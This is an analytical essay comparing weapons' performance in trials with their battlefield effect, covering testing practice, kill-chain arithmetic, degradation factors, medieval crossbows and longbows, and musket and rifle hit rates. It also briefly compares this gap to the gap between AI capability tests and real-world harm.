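# Why new weapons underperform their demonstrations once they reach the battlefield

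## What a demonstration measures and what a battle measures

Before an army issues a new weapon, the manufacturer fires it at a target on a range, the army's own testers repeat the firing more carefully, and sometimes a unit of ordinary soldiers uses it in an exercise. Each of these is a demonstration, which shows what the weapon can do under conditions that the testers control. The weapon's field effect is what it achieves later, in ordinary use and against real opponents. Field effect often falls short of the demonstration and occasionally exceeds it.

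Military historians study the difference between how weapons perform in demonstrations and in battle, as do operational researchers, who apply mathematics and statistics to military problems. The difference matters to governments deciding what to buy and to commanders who plan around the purchase. A similar question has come up about AI systems. Developers use structured tests to measure whether a system can, for instance, break into a computer network, but the results do not establish how much harm the system would do outside the test.

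### Trials, tests and combat records

A technical trial is the developer's own check on the weapon. *The Evaluation of Small Arms Effectiveness Criteria* (1975), a study for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes how the US Army tested new rifles and machine guns. Early on, technicians fired one to three prototypes in a laboratory to learn about chamber pressure, muzzle velocity and wear. At the end of development, expert firers shot three to ten later versions, while testers measured the spread of the shots and simulated dust, mud, rain and extreme cold. Such trials are good for the narrow purpose of comparing weapons, because the firer, the ammunition and the distance stay the same, so a difference between two rifles probably comes from the rifles.

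The Army then ran a "service test" before it adopted a major new weapon. Some 20 to 30 soldiers of varying skill, none of them under fire, each fired several hundred rounds at targets that popped up at unknown distances. They also fired the existing weapon for comparison. According to the same study, factory contracts were occasionally so imprecise that the weapons issued to troops were significantly less effective than the ones that had passed the test.

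An operational test puts the weapon in the hands of ordinary users, under realistic conditions and against an opposing side. The U.S. Army's small-arms test at Fort Ord, California, in 1965 and 1966 was only partly operational, because whole squads advanced, assaulted and defended by day and night but faced arrays of targets instead of an enemy. Practice later became stricter. In 1983 Congress created a Pentagon office for operational testing, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). By law, a major weapon cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has been through such a test, as the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) explains. DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions* calls for typical operators and maintainers, weapons that match the production model, an adequate stand-in for the threat and the pace of work that planners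 expect in wartime. The U.S. Code also bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the test, unless the Pentagon plans for them to operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat.

Career incentives are one reason for the strictness. The National Research Council panel gave a sketch, which it admitted was slightly exaggerated, of programme managers who are promoted when their weapon reaches the next stage of approval and so have a motive to keep bad news from Congress. But results also fall when testers are honest. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) reports that reliability estimates from operational tests tend to be considerably lower than those from late developmental tests, so part of the decline from demonstration to battlefield happens before the weapon reaches combat.

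A combat record consists of the counts, reports and recollections that survive from fighting. It has a realism that every test lacks, but the data are usually poor. For *Small Arms, Small Data*, Salt (2016) searched for figures on shooting accuracy and found 83 usable data points in 19 sources. Only 22 of those points came from combat. Very few sources stated the weapon, range, target size, type of fire and conditions together.

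Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel who spent years quantifying old battles, still preferred such records. In *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (1990), he argued that every exercise, trial and experiment leaves out "fear in a lethal environment". He estimated that the error in historical data was usually well under a factor of two, but he was referring to battle outcomes, casualty rates and rates of advance. Records of the hits scored by a single weapon are thinner, as Salt's search showed.

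| | Technical trial | Operational test | Combat record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Known type, in plain view, often at a known distance | Realistic types that the crew has to find | Whatever the enemy exposes |
| Crew | Technicians or expert firers | Ordinary soldiers with normal training | Ordinary soldiers, often tired and afraid |
| Weather | Testers choose or simulate it | Whatever the test site offers on the day | Any |
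| Supply | Fresh ammunition, specialists at hand | The army's own maintainers, for a short period | The army's own supply, possibly under attack |
| Opponent | None | Troops or devices that imitate the enemy | An enemy who shoots back and adapts |

### Performance and wider effect

When people say that a weapon "underperformed", they may mean that it hit or worked less often in combat than in trials, or that it changed battles or wars less than expected. These claims are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other.

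Performance here means everything up to the hit or the kill. The 1975 small-arms study divides it into performance characteristics and measures of effectiveness. Performance characteristics are properties such as the spread of the shots, the depth of penetration and the force of the recoil. Measures of effectiveness, such as the number of hits over time on a group of targets, are meant to capture the combined effect of these properties in a fight. A rifle with better range and penetration than its rival can still produce fewer hits if it is also heavier and so tires and slows the person carrying it.

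*Modelling the mobile land battle* (1999), a review of evidence on how soldiers' skills degrade in battle, concludes that in small actions a successful defence depends less on how many attackers it kills than on whether its line stays unbroken. A better rifle could therefore raise the attackers' losses without changing the result, if the defenders at one point in the line stopped fighting. The Dupuy Institute, summarising Dupuy's historical work, reports that whole armies have also rarely matched new weapons with suitable tactics, and that bloody, inconclusive battles were a common result. In such cases the armies lacked doctrine, a settled way of using their weapons together.

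A weapon can also perform poorly and still have a large wider effect. One that seldom hits may pin an enemy in his trenches or force him to move only at night.

Judging whether a weapon performed worse in battle than in its demonstration requires comparing its success rates in the two. Judging whether it affected the battle less than expected requires estimating how the battle would have gone without it, which no record contains. The answer also depends on whose expectation is used, since the same weapon can fall short of a salesman's expectations and exceed those of a sceptical general staff.

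### The chain of steps

A weapon has its effect only if every step in a sequence succeeds. Suppose a two-person crew has a new guided missile for use against vehicles. The crew must be in the right place with a working missile, see the vehicle, and fire before the vehicle disappears or the crew has to take cover. The missile must hit, and the hit must disable the vehicle. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of these five steps.

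| Step | Firing range | Good conditions | Hard fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew in place with a working missile | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Crew sees the vehicle | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Crew gets a shot off | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Missile hits | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Hit disables the vehicle | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Whole chain | 64% | 33% | 3% |

If a missile must complete five steps to disable a vehicle and each step works 80% of the time, it succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%, of the time. If each step works 50% of the time, it succeeds about 3% of the time and disables about a tenth as many vehicles. Crews interviewed about the drop would describe about a dozen ordinary difficulties, but no single major failure.

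The firing-range column shows why demonstrations mislead even when nobody cheats. The testers deliver the missile, park the vehicle in the open and let the crew take its time, which sets three of the steps to 100% and leaves only two to measure. If they count only hits, they measure just one step, and the figure in the brochure is 80%.

The same arithmetic limits what a better weapon can do. If crews in hard fighting had a missile that never missed, the chain's overall success rate would rise only from 3% to about 6%. Money spent on binoculars, spare parts or training might have done as much.

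A single broken step can produce the same final number. If four steps stay at 80% but the enemy hides his vehicles so well that crews see only one in twenty, the whole chain succeeds about 2% of the time. Hiding is a countermeasure, an action an opponent takes to reduce a weapon's effect, and an opponent has every reason to attack whichever step is easiest to disrupt. It is therefore hard to tell why a weapon did poorly in the field without figures for each step, which combat records seldom provide.

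The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken given that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying campaign averages instead can give an estimate about a tenth of the true figure, because weather, fatigue and fear each affect several steps at once. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each succeeds 90% of the time on clear days and 10% of the time on foggy ones. If half the days are clear and half are foggy, each step averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 3% chance of success. The true chance is about 30%, because the attack succeeds 59% of the time on clear days and almost never in fog. A crew that has already spotted a vehicle is probably working on a clear day, so its later steps are likelier to succeed.

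Armed forces call a chain of this kind a "kill chain". The National Academies' *Necessary DoD Range Capabilities to Ensure Operational Superiority of U.S. Defense Systems* (2021) adopts a definition that runs from understanding what is happening, through deciding what to do, to acting. A firing trial covers only the last part of the acting. At a workshop for that study, Colonel Jason Eckberg, a Defense Department official, said testing needed to shift from one-on-one tests of a single platform to tests with many components that assess a whole force.

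Computer models of combat have had a similar flaw. The Military Operations Research Society's *Human Behavior and Performance as Essential Ingredients in Realistic Modeling of Combat* (1989) reports that reviews over about a decade agreed unanimously that the models failed to account for how people act and perform in battle. A model that uses hit rates from the range and leaves out the effects of fear on crews gives planners overly optimistic estimates.

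### The degradation factor and its denominator

Analysts can quantify the gap by dividing a weapon's performance in a trial by its performance in combat, which gives its degradation factor. A missile that hits 80% of the time on the range and 40% in combat has a factor of 2. Both figures must describe the same weapon and use the same measure. Most problems come from the measure, because people calculate rates with different denominators.

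Suppose an army buys 100 missiles and sends 60 to the front, where crews fire 30 and destroy 12 vehicles. The kill probability, the share of shots or launches that destroy their target, is 40%. The success rate is 20% per missile sent and 12% per missile bought. In the trial, the testers fired every missile they brought and destroyed a vehicle with 80% of them, so the trial rate is 80% by all three measures. The degradation factor, the trial rate divided by the battlefield rate, can therefore be correctly reported as 2 per missile fired, 4 per missile sent or nearly 7 per missile bought.

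Which rate to use depends on the question. An engineer improving the guidance needs the rate per shot. A commander deciding how many missiles to send forward needs the rate per missile sent, and a finance ministry has some reason to look at the rate per missile bought, though missiles still in storage may yet succeed. Each rate can mislead. The rate per shot overstates the effectiveness of a weapon that crews fire only when the target is perfect. It understates the value of a machine gun whose crew fires mostly to keep the enemy's heads down, which is a good reason to record near misses as well as hits, as the 1975 small-arms study recommends.

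Officials can change the denominator even within one test. In American practice, the National Research Council panel explains, a "scoring conference" of about six to eight people, including the programme manager's representatives, reviews possible failures and decides which to count. If 14 of 20 launches succeed, the success rate is 70%. If the conference rules that the range caused four of the failures and excludes them, the rate rises to 88%, and a degradation factor later calculated from the published rate is a quarter larger.

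A change of target can also distort the comparison. A standing man in the open is easier to hit than a helmet above a wall, so Salt converted his hit rates into angular error, which does not depend on the target's size. *Modelling the mobile land battle* finds that only a modest proportion of weapon crews contribute fully in mortal combat, and that the differences in this proportion between armies are fairly stable. A factor from one army's war may therefore not apply to another's.

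If the ratio between a weapon's performance in trials and in battle held steady from war to war, planners could forecast its battlefield performance by dividing the trial result by that ratio. Dupuy called exercises useless for checking models of combat because riflemen were seven to ten times less effective in battle. That conclusion is too strong, since planners can correct for even a large error if it is constant. The correction becomes unreliable when the error varies, and only a comparison across weapons and wars can show how much it varies.

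### Gaps in both directions

The factor can fall below 1, which means the demonstration understated the weapon's effect in the field. Crews who have used a weapon for a year may handle it better than the testers did, or find a use that nobody tried. An opponent who has never faced the weapon has no countermeasure ready, whereas the imitation enemy in a test may know what to expect. Trials can also be harsher than service, as when testers clog a rifle with more mud than most soldiers will ever see.

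The cases run from the crossbow through muskets and rifles, early machine guns, tanks, bombers and guided missiles to the missiles, glide bombs and drones of the war in Ukraine, and then to AI systems in cyberattacks, laboratory biology and persuasion. Because they span several centuries and very different machinery, a pattern common to all of them would be hard to attribute to one technology. For each, there is some evidence of what it could do under controlled conditions and some evidence of what happened in use. The cases include weapons known for transforming war as well as notorious disappointments, because a list of disappointments alone would be certain to confirm the hypothesis. The sample is still not random, and its fairness is debatable, since a weapon that failed so badly that no army ever fielded it has no combat record to compare.

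## Crossbows, 1100 to 1400

A crossbow is a short, stiff bow mounted across a wooden stock. The user pulls the string back until a notched nut catches it, lays a short, thick arrow called a bolt in front of the string, and aims. A trigger then lets the nut turn and release the string. European armies used crossbows beside ordinary bows for almost five hundred years, and some writers claimed they could pierce any armour. Crossbows fell far short of that claim in open battle against shielded men, but they were often very effective when shot from behind a wall.

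The energy a bow stores depends on both the force and the length of the pull. Ralph Payne-Gallwey, an English sportsman who tested old crossbows around 1900, shot a fifteenth-century siege crossbow that took 1,200 pounds of force to draw its string 7 inches, according to The Medieval Combat Society's *Medieval Crossbows*. If the force rises evenly from zero, it averages 600 pounds, so the bow stores 600 × 7 = 4,200 inch-pounds, or about 475 joules. A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre. On the same assumption, a longbow with a 150-pound pull, drawn through about 24 inches, stores 75 × 24 = 1,800 inch-pounds, or about 200 joules. The crossbow takes eight times the force but stores only a little more than twice the energy. It also passes a smaller share of that energy to the bolt, because its short limbs have too little time to reach full speed, according to a hobbyist's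 page, The Beckoning's *The Crossbow vs. the Longbow in the Medieval Period*.

That siege crossbow dates from after the battles described here. Crossbowmen of the First Crusade, in the 1090s, lay almost on their backs, pushed against the bow with both feet and pulled the string with their hands. Welsh, in a popular survey of medieval archery, puts the draw weight of crusaders' crossbows at about 150 pounds. Stirrups, belt hooks and windlasses spread in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries and let soldiers draw stronger bows, but steel bows became common only after 1400.

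The crossbow needed less training than the war bow because its nut held the drawn string. An archer with a war bow has to pull 100 pounds or more and aim at almost the same moment, which takes years of practice. A crossbowman draws the string first, with his legs and back or with a machine, and then aims. The economists Allen and Leeson, in a 2015 paper summarised in Schneier on Security's *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision* (2016), argue that this difference mattered politically. A ruler who wanted longbows had to train large numbers of subjects, who might later join a rebellion. On their account, only England was stable enough to take that risk, while France and Scotland kept the crossbow.

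The crossbow was also slow to shoot because so stiff a bow took time to span. Welsh gives a usual rate of two shots a minute, or four for professionals with a belt hook. A windlass cut the rate to about one. A good archer could shoot six arrows a minute, though the military historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Collections: Why Archers Didn't Volley Fire* (2025), doubts that even the best could keep that up for more than a minute or two.

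### What stands in for a demonstration

Medieval armies left no trial reports for the crossbow. The closest thing to promotional material is a passage by the Byzantine princess Anna Comnena in the *Alexiad*, her history of her father's reign, written about half a century after the First Crusade. She writes that a bolt could pass through a shield and a heavy iron corselet and come out the other side. She also says that one had pierced a bronze statue, that others had buried themselves in city walls, and that a man who is hit dies without feeling the blow.

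She gives this description in her account of a sea fight in the winter of 1096, but the two hits she then reports did much less harm. One bolt went through the top of the helmet of Marianus, a Byzantine commander, and missed his head. Another went through a shield and scale armour and only touched the wearer's side. Marianus was knocked unconscious later in the fight, but by a stone that a priest threw at him after running out of missiles. Both bolts pierced metal, as she claimed, but neither killed anyone.

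The church ban of 1139, which popular histories often cite as further proof of the crossbow's power, did not single out the crossbow as uniquely deadly. Canon 29 of the Second Lateran Council forbade, on pain of anathema, the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers" against Christians, which covers ordinary bows as well. H. J. Schroeder's 1937 translation, reprinted in the Medieval Sourcebook's *Tenth Ecumenical Council*, has "slingers and archers", because the Latin word *ballistarii* can mean men who work other missile weapons. Schroeder thought the canon concerned a kind of tournament in which men shot for wagers, and noted that Pope Urban II had condemned the practice in 1097. *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a Polish study of the ban, interprets it as a prohibition on both bow and crossbow in war between Christians, and finds little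 evidence that it changed anything.

Devereaux's *Collections: Punching Through Some Armor Myths* reports modern tests in which Alan Williams, a historian of metallurgy, measured how much energy a point needs to get through each layer of armour. Sixteen layers of linen failed at about 50 joules. A simulated arrowhead split mail rings at 80 joules, went through the padding underneath at 100, and defeated the mail completely at 120. Two millimetres of steel plate needed 175 joules. Williams estimated that a crossbow could deliver at most about 200 joules, at point-blank range.

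These figures come from ideal hits on armour that did not move. A strike at 45 degrees needs about a third more energy, which raises the requirement for the steel plate to about 233 joules, more than Williams's best crossbow could deliver. The 200-joule ceiling may be too low for the largest weapons. A user of the myArmoury forum describes a replica with a 1,280-pound pull that shot very heavy bolts at 433 and 488 joules, though its bow was a metre and a half wide.

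Results from longbow tests vary even more. In *Technological Determinisms of Victory at the Battle of Agincourt*, the medieval military historian Kelly DeVries (2015) contrasts 2005 trials at Britain's Defence Academy, in which arrows went through plate easily, with a television test in which they went a quarter to half an inch into plate on an unmoving wooden dummy 25 feet away. DeVries had already objected to the Defence Academy's methods in print.

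### From the string to the body

All such tests begin with a square hit on armour, but in battle most shots missed or hit a shield. Devereaux estimates what happens to arrows shot at close-order infantry with large shields. Between two-thirds and three-quarters fly over the formation or land in the gaps between men. At least three-quarters of the rest hit shields, and about three-quarters of those that get past the shields hit helmets, greaves or other solid armour. Of the few that wound, about two-thirds strike arms, feet or lower legs and may not stop the man.

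The table tracks 1,000 arrows through these steps. The last column does the same for an imaginary crossbow whose bolts pierce every helmet and breastplate.

| What is left of 1,000 shots | Arrows, on Devereaux's estimates | Bolts that pierce all armour |
|---|---|---|
| After misses and empty space | 250 | 250 |
| After shields | 63 | 63 |
| After helmets and solid armour | 16 | 63 |
| After wounds that do not disable | 5 | 21 |

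Perfect penetration raises the chance that a shot kills or disables an attacker from about 0.5% to about 2%, but the slow reload cancels most of this gain. Infantry at a quick march need about two and a quarter minutes to cross the last 200 metres. If there is one archer for each attacker, each attacker faces 13.5 arrows in that time and has about a 7% chance of being killed or disabled. A crossbowman shooting twice a minute sends only 4.5 bolts, which gives a chance of about 2% with bolts no better than arrows and about 9% with bolts that always penetrated, with real crossbows somewhere in between.

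A real bolt might do better against a shield. Devereaux treats a decent shield as nearly perfect protection against arrows, but Comnena describes a bolt going through one, and Welsh quotes Bishop Guy of Amiens on crossbowmen shattering English shields at Hastings in 1066. A bolt that gets through has less energy left for the mail behind the shield, so the gain is probably smaller than these passages suggest.

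The model is one historian's rough estimate, and Devereaux checks it against battles. At Marathon in 490 BC, about 10,000 Greek infantry charged a Persian army made up mostly of archers. 192 Greeks died, many of them in the hand-to-hand fighting that followed. That fits a low casualty rate from arrows, although the figure leaves out the wounded.

### Crécy, 1346

On 26 August 1346 King Philip VI of France caught up with the invading army of Edward III of England near Crécy, in northern France. Philip's force had marched through a long, hot day, as Barber describes in *Edward III and the Battle of Crécy*, and dusk was close. Philip sent forward highly regarded mercenary crossbowmen from Genoa, hoping their bolts would drive the English to flight before the French cavalry charged.

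The best-known account is by the chronicler Jean Froissart, who was a child at the time. In the passage that opens DeVries (2007), *The introduction and use of the pavise in the Hundred Years War*, the Genoese shout to frighten the English, advance, shout twice more and begin to shoot. The English archers take one step forward and shoot so thickly that the arrows look like snow. The Genoese, hit in the arms, heads and faces, cut their bowstrings, throw down their crossbows and run. They ran into the French cavalry coming up behind them, and the confusion helped to ruin the French attack.

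A crossbowman's main protection in the open was the pavise, a large shield that he could prop on the ground and reload behind. At Crécy, the Genoese crossbowmen's pavises were still in the baggage train, according to History Hit's *10 Facts About the Battle of Crécy*. Each man therefore stood exposed for perhaps half a minute between shots, while an English archer could shoot three arrows for every bolt. Some accounts give each Genoese only 12 bolts, enough for about six minutes of shooting.

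Wet strings are the most disputed explanation. The chronicler Jean de Venette wrote that a downpour soaked the crossbow strings, while the English took theirs off and kept them dry. Payne-Gallwey tested this by keeping a steel crossbow under water for 24 hours, and its tight, waxed string did not slacken noticeably. He then soaked a crossbow with a looser string, of the kind he believed the Genoese used, for half an hour. When he bent the bow, the string stretched an inch too far and lost its tension. Rain could therefore have weakened the Genoese shooting, but Payne-Gallwey doubted that it changed the result, because longbows shot faster and, in his view, farther. Josef Alm, another historian of the crossbow, suspected that the Genoese had invented an excuse.

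Much else is uncertain. Froissart counted about 15,000 Genoese, but the Florentine chronicler Villani put the number at 6,000, according to an editor's note to the translation hosted by the University of Warwick. Some contemporaries called the Genoese traitors, and others cowards. DeVries and Capponi, in *The Genoese Crossbowmen at Crécy*, point out that little has been written about who these men were, and that the king decided to send them in unprepared.

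The Genoese stopped shooting long before anyone could learn whether their bolts pierced English armour, so the penetration tests have almost no bearing on their defeat. Crossbowmen had been fighting from behind shields for generations, so the Genoese also had the suitable tactics that, in Dupuy's account, new weapons usually lack.

### Walls, rooftops and spearmen

At Jaffa in 1192, during the Third Crusade, Richard I of England formed his infantry into a ring, with a pair of crossbowmen between every two spearmen. Welsh reports that one man in each pair shot while the other loaded, and that the ring drove off repeated charges by Turkish cavalry. The formation made up for the crossbow's slow reloading by protecting the crossbowmen as they loaded and letting them shoot at a steadier rate. Chinese armies had solved the same problem by drilling ranks of crossbowmen to take turns shooting, but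 Devereaux knows of no evidence that Europeans did so.

Crossbowmen could get the same cover more easily from a wall or a building. At Lincoln in 1217, crossbowmen fighting for the young Henry III seized a town gate, spread out over the rooftops and shot down into the army of rebel barons until it was disordered enough for a charge to break it. Richard I died of an infected wound in 1199 after a defender on the wall of a French castle hit him in the shoulder with a crossbow bolt.

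Much of the difference comes from how long the attackers are exposed. Men who attack a wall must stay within close range while they climb or dig, and defenders in projecting towers can shoot at them from the side, past their shields. If one crossbowman shoots at each attacker for 20 minutes, he shoots 40 bolts. Even if each bolt has only the arrow's 0.5% chance of putting a man out of action, about 18% of the attackers would be lost, compared with 2% in a quick march across open ground.

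Rulers bought crossbows and bolts in large quantities. Edward I's army in Anglesey had 170,000 bolts in 1283, and in 1301 he asked for crossbows with mechanical spanning gear to defend Linlithgow, in Scotland. Such orders show that experienced buyers valued the weapon, and are better evidence of its worth than a famous death by crossbow. But nobody recorded how many bolts the defenders of any castle shot for each man they hit, so we cannot calculate a degradation factor.

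### DeVries against Rogers

If such weapons disabled so few men per shot, historians who credit them with whole victories may be wrong. DeVries (1997), in *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs*, made that argument about the English longbow. He observed that since at least the sixteenth century most historians had believed the longbow transformed English strategy and tactics, and many had credited it with the victories from Dupplin Moor in 1332 to Agincourt in 1415. DeVries argued that a weapon can be effective without killing many people, though it never wins a battle alone. In his account, archers mattered because they wounded horses, broke up formations and funnelled the attackers towards the English men-at-arms, who then won the fight hand to hand.

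The best evidence for this case is in DeVries's later article on Agincourt. No chronicler of the battle, English or French, names the longbow as the sole cause of victory. The French writer Jean Juvenal des Ursins wrote that the arrows "scarcely harmed" the well-armoured French, though they maddened the horses. Other accounts stress the deep mud and the archers who dropped their bows and waded in with mallets. DeVries also notes that earlier English armies had won with no more archers than men-at-arms. At Formigny in 1450, the French closed with the English longbowmen and beat them.

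Clifford Rogers, another historian of the Hundred Years War, replied in the same journal in 1998, in *The Efficacy of the English Longbow*, that arrows killed and wounded men in large numbers and often decided battles. Chronicles strongly support this view. Thomas Walsingham wrote of Frenchmen at Agincourt falling to arrows "here fifty, here sixty". Tito Livio Frulovisi thought that the French knights would have broken the English line if arrows had not killed or wounded most of them. The Lanercost chronicler described Scots at Halidon Hill in 1333 as blinded and wounded in the face before they reached the English. Armoured men would not lower their heads, crowd together and turn back if arrows were harmless, so the disorder that DeVries emphasises depends on arrows being dangerous to at least some of the men.

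The dispute partly reflects national bias, since English writers credited the arrows and French writers the armour. The answer also depends on the ratio of archers to attackers. At Devereaux's rate, one archer per attacker disables about 7% of an infantry advance, and DeVries looks right. Five archers per attacker disable nearly 30%, not counting men exhausted by lighter wounds and bruises. At Agincourt only about 800 horsemen charged an English army with thousands of archers, and in a simulation by the historian Michael Livingston, which Devereaux cites, well over half of them failed to reach the line. Rogers's position is strongest at Agincourt and weakens as the attackers become more numerous and carry better shields.

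The crossbow fares better by DeVries's standard, because it was often used to keep enemies at a distance. Frankish armies on the First Crusade put crossbowmen at the head of their columns to hold off Turkish horse archers, and Philip II of France placed them in his rearguard in 1214 on the way to the battle of Bouvines.

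## Muskets and rifles on the range and in combat

Records of hit rates survive for muskets and rifles but not for crossbows. Most come from firing ranges and a few from battles. On the range, soldiers often hit the target with a large share of their shots at short distances and with far fewer at long ones. In battles from the Napoleonic Wars to Vietnam, it usually took several hundred shots to cause one casualty.

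### Volleys at a screen

A musket was a muzzle-loading gun with a smooth barrel that fired a lead ball at about 300 metres a second. The ball flew less straight than a rifle bullet, which spins because of spiral grooves in the rifle's barrel. Infantry therefore stood shoulder to shoulder and fired together at another block of men, and armies tested muskets on similarly large targets. In 1810 the Prussians fired at a target 90 metres long and 1.8 metres high, about the size of an enemy column, according to Military History Visualized's *[Waterloo] Napoleonic Era Infantry Combat vs. Modern Combat*. They hit it with 60% of their shots at 70 metres, 40% at 140 metres and 5% at 210 metres.

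The Prussian reformer Gerhard von Scharnhorst had a company of grenadiers, the best-trained infantry, fire six kinds of musket at a sheet the size of a company. Another tester, Müller, compared veterans with raw recruits. Palouse Wargaming Journal's *Musketry Effectiveness on the Early Nineteenth Century Battlefield* (2012) plots both sets of results and finds a clear gap between Müller's two groups. This suggests the soldier's skill mattered more than the musket model.

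A solid screen is easier to hit than a row of men. The standard NATO figure for the area of a standing man is 0.37 square metres. If each man in a line takes up 60 centimetres of front, his share of the screen is 0.6 × 1.8, or about 1.1 square metres, and his body fills about a third of it. The 40% hit rate at 140 metres then falls to about 14%, though a second rank or a deep column would stop some of the balls that passed through the gaps.

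### Rounds per casualty

At the battle of Vitoria in Spain, in 1813, the British fired about 800 rounds for each casualty they caused, a rate of 0.125%. Military History Visualized compares this with the 40% the Prussians scored at 140 metres and concludes that the musket was 320 times less effective in combat. This factor depends heavily on distance. It would be 480 if every shot at Vitoria had been fired from 70 metres, and 40 if every shot had been fired from 210. Units often fired from too far away. Allowing for the gaps between men cuts the 320 to about 110.

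Writers of the period made similar estimates. Napier thought one shot in 300 hit, and Guibert one in 500. The French general Duhesme was surprised when his battalion caused only three or four casualties in a long firefight at about 76 metres. At the Prussian trial's hit rate, 500 men firing ten rounds each would have hit the screen 3,000 times.

Up to 20% of shots misfired even in good conditions, and the flint wore out after 25 to 30 shots. Soldiers received almost no training in aiming and seldom adjusted the angle of the musket for distance. Smoke was probably a bigger problem, because the smoke from a formation's first few volleys could hide an enemy only 45 metres away. Misfires alone would reduce hits by a fifth at most, so they explain very little of the hundredfold gap between the range and combat.

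One recorded volley did about as well as the trials. At Göhrde in northern Germany, in 1813, 66 French muskets caused 27 casualties in a Hanoverian militia battalion at 70 yards (64 metres), a rate of 41%. First volleys were usually the most accurate, because soldiers had loaded carefully and could still see. But details of single volleys are rare, and people are more likely to record exceptional ones.

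The historian George Nafziger treated Göhrde as typical. He fitted a curve to Scharnhorst's results and the Göhrde volley, and calculated that four volleys would destroy an attacking force the same size as the defending one. Palouse Wargaming Journal points out that real attacks seldom ended that way. The attackers usually stopped to shoot back or withdrew, or the defenders left before the attackers reached them.

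Later rifles eliminated flints, ramrods and eventually smoke, but soldiers still fired hundreds of rounds for each casualty they caused. Most of the figures below come from Salt's list of sources.

| Action | Weapon | Distance | Rounds per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitoria, 1813 | British muskets | Mixed | About 800 |
| Dek Sarak, Afghanistan, before 1888 | Martini-Henry rifles | About 370 m | 560 (killed only) |
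| Rasau, 1960s, Indonesian attack on a Gurkha company | Mixed | About 55 m | About 860 |
| Australian ambushes, Vietnam | Self-loading rifles | 23 m on average | Over 200 |
| Attack near the Vietnamese border zone, 1968 | AK rifles and RPD machine guns, against men in trenches | About 40 m | 1,000 to 1,250 |

Isegoria's *Only bullets that hit count* mentions much larger figures, as high as 100,000, and calls the ratio highly debatable. Dividing all the ammunition an army used by the casualties it inflicted can give such a number, because the total includes rounds that soldiers lost, left behind or fired in training.

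Rifles were better weapons than muskets, even though the ratio stayed steady. At Vitoria men stood in dense blocks in the open, while soldiers in the later actions lay in trenches or hid in jungle. Taking cover is a countermeasure, and it seems to have cancelled most of the rifle's advantage.

### Salt's angular errors

Salt converted hit rates into angular error, which makes it possible to compare shooting on the range with shooting in combat. He assumed that shots scatter around the target in a bell curve, and calculated the curve's standard deviation, a measure of its width, from the distance, the target's size and the share of shots that hit. He expressed it in mils, each 1/6400 of a circle, or about 10 centimetres at 100 metres. The result includes every cause of a miss, from a shaking hand to firing at the wrong place.

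He then fitted a line to each type of source. With distance *d* in metres, the error in mils is:

- Range trials: 13.1 × *d*^−0.248
- Combat: 4,253 × *d*^−1.089

At 100 metres, this gives a standard deviation of 4.2 mils (about 41 centimetres) on the range and 28 mils (about 2.8 metres) in combat.

Suppose the target is a square half a metre wide, about the size of a man's head and shoulders. A shot hits if it lands within 25 centimetres of the centre both horizontally and vertically. On the range, 25 centimetres is 0.61 standard deviations, and 46% of a bell curve lies that close to its centre, so the chance of a hit is 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%. In combat, 25 centimetres is 0.09 standard deviations, which covers 7% of the curve, and the chance of a hit is about 0.5%. A sevenfold increase in error cuts the chance of a hit by a factor of about 40 because the shot has to be close enough both horizontally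 and vertically.

| Distance | Chance of a hit, range trials | Chance of a hit, combat | Degradation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 84% | 0.4% | About 200 |
| 50 m | 48% | 0.5% | About 100 |
| 100 m | 21% | 0.5% | About 40 |

In the combat column, the fitted line gives a scatter of about three metres whether the enemy is 25 or 100 metres away, so being closer barely improves accuracy. The gap between range and combat accuracy is therefore widest at short distances, where shooting looks easiest on the range.

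The range figures are less reliable than the combat figures. The range trials differed so much that distance explains only about 8% of the variation in their results (R² = 0.08). Errors ran from under 1 mil for a Bren gun firing single shots to 34.5 mils for the same gun firing bursts at a moving target. The 21% is therefore a rough average, and a careful marksman would do much better.

The combat line fits well, with an R² of 0.81, but 15 of its 22 points come from Australians in Vietnam and British troops in Malaya. Both fought in dense vegetation, at average distances of 23 to 70 metres. Salt found no combat figures between 70 and 148 metres, so the 0.5% at 100 metres is an interpolation. He also had to assume the size of nearly every combat target. He lists the Australian figures as shots per kill, whereas range trials count every hit. If the Australians wounded two men for each one they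 killed, their true hit rate was three times higher. These problems could plausibly make the factor of 40 several times smaller, but they are unlikely to eliminate the gap.

Military analysts allow for part of the gap between range and combat accuracy. One computer model in Salt's list uses US Army figures for a soldier firing an M16 rifle while lying down, with an error of 9.6 mils at 100 metres. That gives a hit chance of about 4%, a fifth of the range figure but about eight times the combat figure.

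### Rowland's exercises and battles

David Rowland, a British defence analyst, studied whole units, using data from field exercises in which soldiers fired simulated weapons that recorded hits. The defenders' rifles stopped almost every attack in the exercises, even after he allowed for the difference between a proving ground and open country, but attacks in real wars had often succeeded. Dupuy recounts that Rowland therefore compared the exercises with records of more than 100 small-unit battles from the Boer War and the two world wars. Rowland concluded that being under real fire cut soldiers' performance by a further factor of seven to ten. He published the result in 1986 and later expanded the work into a book, *The Stress of Battle* (2006).

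Dupuy's two descriptions of this factor do not agree. In one, it comes on top of a "comparable" loss between the proving ground and the field, which would make the total loss a factor of about 50 to 100. In the other, it is the whole loss, leaving small arms with between one-seventh and one-tenth of their theoretical effectiveness. Salt's figures fit the first version better, since his factor is about 40 at 100 metres and 100 at 50 metres. The eightfold difference between the computer model and combat is close to Rowland's seven to ten, but the data are so rough that the match may be a coincidence.

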